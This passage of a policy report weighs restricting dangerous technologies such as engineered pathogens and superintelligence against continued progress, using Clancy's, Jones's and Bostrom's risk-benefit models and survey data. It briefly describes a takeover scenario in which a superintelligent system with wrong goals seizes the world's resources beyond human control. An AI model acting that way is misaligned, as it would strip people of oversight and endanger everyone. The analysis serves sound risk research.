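| Policy | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 20 | 9.6% |
| All technology at half speed | Year 20 | Year 40 | 18.2% |
| All technology at double speed | Year 5 | Year 10 | 4.9% |
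| Weapon delayed by 5 years, defence brought forward by 5 | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0 |

Slowing everything down doubles the dangerous period, but developing the defence before the weapon removes it. A permanent halt before year 10 would also prevent the catastrophe, but would give up every other invention. The example assumes that the defence works completely and that researchers can advance it without advancing the weapon. The second assumption often fails in biology, because researchers who study how a virus might evolve so they can design vaccines may also discover how to make it more dangerous.

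In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and his colleagues added that a technology can reduce risk by making a dangerous technology safer, by defending people against it, or by replacing it. For coal power, these would be carbon capture equipment, sea walls, and solar panels. Replacement is often the easiest to win support for, since users lose little by switching.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focused mainly on defence in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized or differential. He would speed up work on air filtration, vaccines, secure software and tools for checking claims online. Air filters protect people whoever the attacker is, so nobody has to decide which governments or companies can be trusted with dangerous tools. But defences may not be ready in time for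 very capable AI. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that countries prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if necessary.

Joy rejected protective technology as the main solution. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world, and Joy replied that they might attack it instead. He also thought that developing shields against genetic engineering and robotics would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This is a serious objection to Drexler's machines, and perhaps to relying on powerful AI to control other AI, but not a convincing one to air filters or sewage testing.

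### How much to give up

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His proposal was narrower than giving up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as whole fields. He thought golden rice, which scientists had engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing, and his main fear about genetic engineering was that someone would create a plague. He denied being a Luddite and said the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, but he wanted people to look beyond "perpetual economic growth".

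Bill Joy's predictions show how restricting too many technologies can prevent useful advances. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from individual molecules, was likely within 20 years, but it has not happened. His expectation that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 looks much more plausible. Genetic engineering, meanwhile, helped to produce covid vaccines and a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, which regulators first approved in 2023. A ban on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in 2000 would have prevented these benefits, partly to avoid the danger of assemblers, which do not yet exist.

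The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, thought the new technologies were inevitable. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* dismisses global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic. This objection is strong against abandoning whole industries but weaker against banning one well-defined activity that only a few companies can afford.

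Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict fewer fields than Joy, but they are far more certain of disaster. In their 2025 book, quoted by Lawfare, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose exactly which goals the systems acquire. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and people could not stop it.

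The claim is that catastrophe is inevitable if one particular technology is built, so it gives no reason to stop work on batteries or cancer drugs. Yudkowsky acknowledges that AI itself could do a great deal of good, but he wants a halt to its development, not merely better safety tests. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as saying he will call the book a success if it helps bring about "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down".

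Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book's extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book mostly offers thought experiments. This is a fair criticism of the book's near-certainty, since nobody has observed a superintelligence, but a restriction does not require near-certainty. If extinction would mean losing the equivalent of 1,000 years of present world welfare (F = 1,000), even a 1% risk of it is an expected loss of ten years.

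The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, but calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It does not claim that disaster is certain. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* sets a similar condition, that the risk should first become very low, though not zero.

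In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which makes a more modest request. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder points out that they are asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause. The signatories disagree about whether to use that ability. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

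AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Most computing, and even most AI, would be below that level.

Amodei signed the July statement and made a more detailed proposal in September. He wants independent evaluators to work inside each leading company, democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. But he writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believes an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

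In his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. This fits his earlier advice, from *The Adolescence of Technology*, to "intervene as surgically as possible". He also has a financial interest in whether AI development is paused or stopped, since his company is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

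Amodei and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether safety research can succeed soon. If researchers need only one or two more years to learn how to control superintelligence, pacing could prevent extinction with little sacrifice, but if they need decades, pacing would only postpone extinction.

### Why these technologies and not others

Optimists ask why AI should be the exception when so many earlier fears about technology proved exaggerated. One answer is that "technology" is too broad a category for its record to be very informative. The writer Anna Salamon uses the term "bucket error" for treating several different things as one. Her example is a girl who thinks that being a writer means spelling words correctly, so she refuses to admit that she has misspelled one. Technology includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which have little in common. People who praise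 technology's record also tend not to count weapons such as nerve gas.

Optimists can reply that nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the record of earlier inventions is the best evidence available. It is reasonable to presume that a new technology will be beneficial unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. But Joy quotes a much grimmer comparison by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who likened superior robots to the North American mammals that displaced most of South America's marsupials. Whether AI is more like a plough or a competing species depends on what it can do and whether people can control it.

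The record also mostly reflects usual outcomes, but a restriction may be worthwhile because of an unusual one. Someone can believe that AI has a 90% chance of being the best invention ever and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable. A rough calculation shows how small a reduction in risk could justify a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would give half of them another 15 years of life, a one-year delay would lose 450 million years of life, or about 0.056 years of present world welfare. If extinction would lose the equivalent of 1,000 years of present world welfare (F = 1,000), the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. If F is 40, which is closer to a person-affecting view, the reduction must exceed about 0.14 points. The calculation leaves out every benefit except longer life, so the true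 thresholds would be higher.

Pessimists instead ask why the danger should be confined to two fields. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) sees the same basic problem in climate change, nanotechnology, geoengineering and devices that connect brains to computers. The list of feared technologies has also changed. Joy's list did not include mirror bacteria, and few people now put nanotechnology near the top.

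Ord's own estimates support the pessimists here. He gave unforeseen dangers from human activity a one-in-thirty chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, the same as engineered pandemics. If people removed all the risk from AI and pandemics, his estimate of the total risk would fall from one in six to about one in 24. One in thirty over a century is about 0.033% a year. If F is 1,000 and all of that risk comes from new inventions, each year of progress causes an expected loss of 0.33 years of present world welfare, far more than the benefit of 0.02 in the example at the start.

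So anyone who accepts these figures cannot defend the rest of technology on its baseline benefits alone. They also have to show that progress reduces other risks, or that people can recognise new dangers in time to restrict them. The warning about mirror bacteria came before anyone had made them, which is encouraging. Nuclear fission is a worse precedent, because the first bomb was built less than seven years after fission was discovered in 1938. Targeted restriction therefore needs a way to add technologies to the list, and to remove them if the fears prove unfounded.

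When accused of lumping all technology together, general pessimists reply that the harm comes from competition and unforeseen side effects, which accompany nearly every invention. This is largely true, but it justifies watching many technologies rather than stopping them all, because the consequences differ greatly between technologies. Companies that compete recklessly to sell batteries may cause fires and pollution, but they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

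### What the public objects to

Many people who oppose AI have reasons unrelated to extinction. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew then asked those who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, which 27% gave, was that AI weakens human skills and connections.

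Other American surveys in 2025 asked about particular worries. The table gives the questions in shortened form.

| Survey | Question | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Will AI make people worse at thinking creatively? | 53% (16% said better) |
| Pew, June | Will AI make people worse at forming meaningful relationships? | 50% (5% said better) |
| Pew, June | Would you like more control over how AI is used in your life? | 61% |
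| Reuters/Ipsos, August | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% |
| YouGov, June | Are you concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race? | 43% |

These shares do not show how many people oppose AI for each reason, because someone can be concerned about several things on a pollster's list but care strongly about only one. Wanting more control over AI in one's own life is different from fearing that humanity will lose control of it. The surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made that fear more common.

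Support for restricting superintelligence is nevertheless broad. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This figure probably overstates how many would accept a long and costly ban, because the institute campaigns for such restrictions and it is easy to agree with a condition as reasonable as "proven safe".

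Campaigns often appeal to several of these concerns at once. *Say No To Reckless AI*, by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for prohibiting superintelligence but also warns about jobs, childhood, family, faith and community. A parent who signs because chatbots are replacing friendships would still object to them if researchers proved superintelligence safe, while someone who fears only extinction may not object to chatbots.

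Pollsters have rarely asked people who fear extinction from AI what they think of other technologies. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more. AI researchers are not typical of the public, but their answers show that people can fear extinction from a technology and still have high hopes for it. Brennan also points out that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, both assume that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars.

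## Three models that weigh benefits against extinction risk

Someone who accepts most technology but fears a few kinds has to decide how large a danger must be before it outweighs the benefits. The economists Matt Clancy and Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each built a model that answers this for a particular case. Clancy asks whether faster science is worthwhile if it also makes pandemics easier to engineer. Jones and Bostrom ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for advanced AI.

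### Clancy on science and engineered pandemics

Clancy needed an answer because he ran a programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that looked for ways to make science more productive, and some people there worried that this would also bring dangerous discoveries sooner. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he imagines that such grants bring forward a cheap genetic engineering technology from year ten to year nine. If an AI system that can protect people from engineered viruses arrives in year ten, the grants have added a year of danger.

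Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. The pause makes later generations slightly poorer and less healthy. It also delays the start of a dangerous period by a year. During that period, small groups can engineer deadly viruses, and everyone faces an additional chance d of dying from one each year. The danger lasts until something, such as very advanced AI, changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply.

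He introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. Pausing science spares the child one year of the added risk. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so on average the pause saves 2d lifetimes. Its costs arrive later, because discoveries take decades to improve ordinary lives, and they fall only on the grandchild:

- A year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%, which increases lifetime welfare by about 0.125%.
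- Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years each year. Clancy credits 56% of this to science, or 0.19 years, which is 0.26% of a 73-year life.

The pause breaks even when 2d equals 0.125% + 0.26%, so the added risk, d, is about 0.19%. If d is lower than that, the parent should prefer science to continue.

The full model covers the whole world. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a useful technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread worldwide in weeks. He gives the welfare of future people the same weight as the welfare of people alive today. But he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world is transformed, after which he no longer counts any benefit from the paused year of science. The benefits have about a 22% chance of arriving before such a transformation, so this assumption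 greatly reduces the estimated value of science.

He expresses the result as a return on spending, relative to giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred version, medical progress gradually slows, and the same number of babies are born each year with or without the pause. In a simpler version, the pause permanently reduces population growth, and the people who are never born count as a loss.

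| Added yearly risk of death, d | Return in the preferred version | Return in the simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 331 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 68 | 326 |
| 0.0385% (biosecurity experts) | 48 | 239 |
| 0.13% | about 0 | above 0 |
| 0.15% | below 0 | about 0 |

Most of the difference between the versions comes from health and population. Someone with a person-affecting view should therefore use the lower figures, which are still very high and come almost entirely from making people's lives longer and richer. Clancy rounds his preferred return to about 70 in his summary but gives about 60 in his closing discussion.

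#### The forecasts

The two middle rows of the table come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which about 170 people estimated the chances of disasters up to 2100. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and most of the rest were specialists. They made forecasts alone, debated them first within their own group and then in mixed groups, and could revise them after each stage. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 1.5% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, while the median biosecurity expert gave 8%.

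To turn these answers into a value for d, Clancy had to guess how many people such pandemics would kill. He assumed that those killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that larger ones that leave survivors would average 20%. He also assumed that the danger jumps once, around 2037 or 2038. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and he calls the evidence for a jump weak.

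In a world of eight billion people, the superforecasters' d amounts to about 170,000 additional deaths a year on average, and the experts' d to about three million. Both are below the break-even figure of 0.13%, which amounts to more than ten million a year, similar to covid's toll in 2021. So if engineered pandemics cannot end civilization, both groups' forecasts favour continuing science.

The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run it, asked a new group of experts how AI might change the danger. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030,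 but testers found that a model had already done it by the spring of 2025.

These answers do not give a new value for d, because an epidemic that passes the threshold might kill 100,000 people or a billion. But with an added risk of 1.2 percentage points a year, d reaches Clancy's break-even figure of 0.13% only if the average epidemic kills about 11% of humanity, or nearly 900 million people. If it kills 14 million, d is close to the superforecasters' old figure. So an epidemic of this type could be several times more likely than the experts had thought without the deaths alone reversing Clancy's result.

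#### If the danger comes anyway

Pausing science helps only if the dangerous period depends on discoveries that scientists have not yet made. Clancy considers the possibility that scientists have already published everything an attacker needs, and that AI will make this knowledge usable. In that case, continuing science adds no danger, so it is worthwhile at any value of d below 100%. Under the experts' forecast, the return in the simpler version is 305 if the danger has already begun, compared with 227 if a pause could still delay it.

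His own figures make this case quite plausible. If science takes 20 years to become technology, most of the science behind a capability that arrives in 2038 existed by 2018. The 2025 survey also suggests that much of the new danger comes from AI that helps people use existing knowledge. Stopping university research would do little to reduce that danger. The surveyed experts thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to about 0.4%, which supports restricting particular activities.

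#### Adding extinction

The result changes when Clancy allows for viruses that kill everyone or permanently end advanced civilization. He derives a yearly risk of 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) from the superforecasters' tournament forecasts and 0.02286% (1 in 4,375) from the experts' forecasts.

The result is easier to follow with the formula from the start of the report, B − (p × F). The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. At a return of 68, B, the benefit of a year of science, is about 0.03 years of present world welfare, or eleven days of ordinary life for everyone. The extra year of danger adds a p of 0.0000016 on the superforecasters' figure, so the pause breaks even when F, the value of the future, is 0.03 ÷ 0.0000016, or about 19,000 years of present world welfare. If the future is worth more than this, pausing is better.

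| Forecast | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even F, preferred version | Break-even F, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 years | 91,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.02286% | 95 years | 472 years |

F here covers only the time after the world has been transformed. Clancy assumes that a pause would not change how good life is then, so extinction would eliminate that whole future, while a year of science would add nothing to it. If some benefits of science lasted beyond the transformation, the break-even values would be higher.

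Many people would value humanity's future at more than 95 years like the present one, even if they discount the future quite heavily, so on the experts' forecast most of them should prefer to pause. If incomes keep growing by 1% a year and a person discounts future welfare by 1.4% a year, the future is worth about 95 years. In 2023 the American government recommended a rate of 1.1% for the longest-term decisions. On the superforecasters' forecast, pausing is better only for someone whose discount rate is below about 0.05%.

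The choice of forecasters therefore matters more than anything else in the model. Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, for several reasons. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. The people most worried about AI also saw a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid or volcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried saw a 0.01% chance, which suggests that some participants were simply pessimists. In a project reported in 2014, biosecurity experts predicted how many biological attacks various groups would make between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was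 apparently only one.

The evidence about general pessimism is the most persuasive of these, because AI has no obvious connection with asteroids. Success at predicting the group's views is weaker evidence, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so a person with typical views will predict the group well whether or not the group is right. The record of attacks proves little, because even if the true average were 2.75 per decade, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing one or none.

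Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked, and the superforecasters appear to have underestimated how fast technology would advance. They gave an AI system only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

Clancy then estimates the chance that faster science is not worth the risk. Even if the experts are right about the danger, he sees a 50% chance that it is too late for a pause to help. If it is not too late, he sees another 50% chance that faster science would make people safer by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice gives about 6%.

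Clancy acknowledges that a small chance of a very large loss can still decide the matter, but he declines to do the calculation because he distrusts models so far outside historical experience. His probabilities imply an average added extinction risk of about 1 in 65,000, which makes pausing better if F is above roughly 2,000 years. The calculation shows that 94% confidence in science is not enough for someone who places a very high value on the distant future. It does not prove him wrong, because it leaves out the chance that faster science would reduce the risk, which he considers just as likely and which might cancel the increase.

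He recommends using separate policies to speed up science and to lower risk, except in unusually dangerous fields such as research that makes viruses more transmissible. This is close to targeted restriction. He leaves out the danger from AI itself because companies drive AI progress, mostly outside the academic science he studies. His results therefore give no reason to think faster AI is safe.

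### Jones on income and the risk from AI

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) addresses the danger that Clancy leaves out. He asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, if AI could make people much richer but could also kill everyone. Stanford GSB, his business school, explains the model with an example in which very fast growth comes with a 1% chance each year that AI ends the world.

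Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Jones values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year, so welfare starts at 6 on a scale where each 10% rise in income adds roughly 0.1. This assumes that γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 1. In the first year, AI raises welfare by about 1.7%, which outweighs the 1% risk of losing all of it. As welfare rises, the same 0.1 becomes a smaller share of the total. After 40 years, welfare reaches 10 and the gain falls to 1%, equal to the risk, so people should stop using AI in this way. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is one in three.

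The answer is very different if extra consumption loses its value faster. This table applies the same reasoning to three values of γ.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

Jones describes models with a γ of 1 as "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". When γ is 2 or above, even infinite wealth can add only a limited amount of welfare, so comfortable people have little reason to risk their lives for more. Surveys of happiness suggest a γ of about 1, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner used 1.5. The evidence is therefore consistent with accepting either an 8% or a 33% risk of extinction, which is too wide a range to guide a decision.

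The length of humanity's future makes no difference in this simple version. Higher incomes improve every later year and extinction removes them all, so a longer future increases the benefit and the loss equally. Clancy assumes the opposite, that the benefits stop when the world is transformed. If the gains from AI would still come eventually after a delay, waiting would lose only a few years of them, and Jones's higher figures would not apply.

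Jones also considers what happens if AI reduces death rates. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that this greatly increases the total risk worth taking. A person who already has plenty to spend may care little about a larger income but a great deal about living longer.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's own model is mostly about living longer. Some critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He thinks the comparison is wrong because it suggests people would be safe if they did not play, when about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without it, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years of better health.

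He takes a person-affecting view, so he counts only the welfare of people who already exist. In the simplest version of the model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have on average 40 more years to live without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. With x as the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

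(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how long the new lives would be and how much people value distant years. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life. If people valued each year 3% less than the one before, it would be 44%, even with a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he does not conclude that anyone should launch a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The calculation behind that figure compares launching now only with never launching, but people may be able to wait until the system is safer. It also leaves out future generations, whom he sets aside for later work. Nobody can fully control the launch date either, because a badly run pause might move the work to the military or to less careful countries,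 or might never end.

#### When waiting is possible

In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk every year, but people also die every year while they wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. From Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, it follows that people should wait until

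risk of catastrophe = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below this level, they should launch at once. The table uses his values for the death rates, 2.5% and 0.07%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

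Slow safety research can be a reason to launch sooner. If a year of research lowers the risk by a hundredth, from 50% to 49.5%, waiting that year saves an expected 0.5% of people from catastrophe. But 2.5% of people die during the year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so the delay loses more lives than it saves. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes low, so the wait is also short. The wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

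A death rate of 2.5% a year is far too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by 40 years of remaining life, which would be right if people of all ages were equally likely to die. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of humanity a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore overestimates deaths during a short wait by a factor of about three. With the actual death rate and some allowance for aging, the best wait in the middle of the table rises from 9 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 8%.

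Bostrom then adjusts the 9-year wait, keeping his original death rate. Discounting future years by 3% increases the wait to about 11 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to about 7 years. However good life becomes, the wait never falls below about three and a half years, since people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Bostrom also finds that the best policy becomes a little more cautious if people value additional years less when they already expect a long life.

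The most important addition is that safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest in the first weeks or months after they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help them. After about a year, progress would slow down again. In this version, the best policy is one Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is often best to pause for months or a few years once such a system exists, and it can even be worth getting there faster to have time for the pause.

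The advice to hurry relies on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. It also assumes that developers who have raced to build such a system will then be able to pause. Bostrom says that a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but that any such lead is now only a few months. If that pause is unlikely, people should be much less willing to hurry beforehand.

He also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. With such tests, deciding in advance how to respond to the results is better than fixing a launch date. People would launch soon if the system kept passing and keep working on it if it kept failing. The tests he models can detect systems that are clearly terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

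Medical progress without superintelligence would also reduce the number of lives lost while waiting for safer AI. If it cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would lose fewer lives than a ten-year wait would now. This is a reason to speed up research on ageing while slowing the most dangerous AI work.

#### Who would gain from an early launch

Bostrom points out that people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, his formula implies that someone with ten years to live should accept a launch at a risk of about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after the launch. Waiting a year wouldn't lower that person's life expectancy, so any risk is a reason to wait, unless life after the launch would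 be much better.

Bostrom adds that people who give extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, because the worst-off usually have fewer years left. This assumes that the benefits would reach them. Poor countries have often waited decades for new medicines, and if only the rich received a treatment, giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour a later launch.

### Replies to Bostrom

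The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that future generations matter enormously. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy reply to critics who call the recommendations reckless, namely that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before the promised second half of the analysis.

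Philosophers often study one view at a time, and Bostrom says in the introduction that he is assuming the person-affecting view. He has since said that he would not defend it as the whole truth about ethics. But he concludes without that qualification that the right comparison is surgery and not Russian roulette, and a busy official might remember only the conclusion.

The omission also changes the answer greatly. Suppose that later generations' welfare is worth 10,000 years of present world welfare, and that they will exist unless launching superintelligence kills everyone. In the simplest version of the model, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 12%. If later generations' welfare is worth 100,000 years, it falls to 1.3%. If superintelligence also removed a 10% risk of extinction from other causes, the acceptable risk would rise by about ten percentage points.

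Counting future generations also makes waiting much more attractive. If only their welfare matters, people should keep waiting while each year of safety research reduces the danger from AI by more than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. If other causes carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. For existing people, with the same rate of progress, Bostrom calculated a wait of 9 years, which leaves a risk of 19%. He argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

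Häggström next objects that Bostrom misdescribes what existing people want. Many of them care about future generations, so an analysis of their preferences cannot leave those generations out. He also thinks that the average person, if asked, would accept less than a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people who are hostile to a strange offer at first can change their minds later. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for those now alive. He argues that the effects roughly cancel, because old people want their grandchildren to be safe and young people want their grandparents to live.

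People can care whether there are future generations even if they care less about them than about people alive today. Governments do spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in a thousand years, but even a small concern for future people could matter a great deal when the risk is extinction.

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, which Häggström says Bostrom never mentions. Patients decide about their own operations, and if they die, their families survive. A company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could collect that consent, but this is a poor reason to risk people's lives without it.

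Bostrom's formula also depends only on the expected share of people who die, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that plan, even though it slightly increases average life expectancy. Someone with a person-affecting view can reject it too, because they can care only about existing people and still think it wrong to sacrifice most of them for the others. The 97% figure therefore comes as much from adding up years of life as from leaving out future generations.

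The table sets out what each model counts and the change that would reverse its answer.

| Model | What it counts | Answer | What reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy, without extinction | Income and health gained from a year of science, against deaths from engineered viruses | Science should continue | An added death rate above 0.13% to 0.15% a year |
| Clancy, with extinction | The same, plus the value of humanity's future, but no risk from AI itself | Science should continue on the superforecasters' figures, unless the future is worth more than 19,000 to 91,000 years | The experts' figures, if the future is worth more than 95 to 472 years |
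| Jones | Higher consumption, against a yearly chance that AI kills everyone | Accept a one-in-three risk of extinction if γ is 1 | A γ of 2 or more, which cuts the acceptable risk to a few per cent |
| Bostrom | Longer and better lives for people now alive, against deaths during the wait and the risk at launch | Launch after a modest delay, often at a substantial risk | Counting future generations, which favours waiting until the risk is very low |

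## Whether dangerous technologies can be restricted without stopping the rest

Clancy would handle the most dangerous biological research separately from the rest of science, and Bostrom would delay superintelligence while medicine advances. Both assume that people can hold back one kind of technology while others continue. In a 1955 *Fortune* article, *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann called this a "pseudosolution". He was then a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission and had seen attempts at such control firsthand. If he was right, a government can't prevent engineered pandemics without stopping technological progress altogether.

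### Von Neumann's reasons

He gave three main reasons:

1. Shared knowledge. Technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that, in the long run, only "a total elimination of all technological progress" could hold back any one of them.
2. Shared tools. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".
3. Rivals. Harmful techniques have military uses, so whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. The ban would therefore have to apply worldwide, and an authority able to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts.

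His evidence was the attempt to keep military science secret, which he thought worked for perhaps five years at a time. He also believed that banning inventions was so foreign to industrial civilization that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened. He would have preferred to abolish war, but expected humanity would have to rely on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

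A government can let knowledge spread and still control materials, equipment or uses, so secrecy is a poor test of whether restriction can work. Ćirković argues that no branch of technology appears without repeated development and testing. If so, people usually have several chances to intervene between a scientific idea and a working weapon. Clancy replies to von Neumann that if AI may soon transform the world, developing some technologies a few years ahead of others could be quite valuable. In the earlier example of a weapon that arrives ten years before the defence against it, delaying only the weapon by five years cuts the chance of catastrophe from 9.6% to 4.9%.

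Separation can also be partial. In the illustrative example at the start, with F at 1,000, the safe bundle of inventions was worth 0.018 years of present world welfare and the dangerous bundle −0.048. Suppose that a restriction also prevents a share k of the safe bundle, and that people manage to produce a share e of the dangerous bundle anyway. Then

value of restricting = 0.018 × (1 − k) − 0.048 × e.

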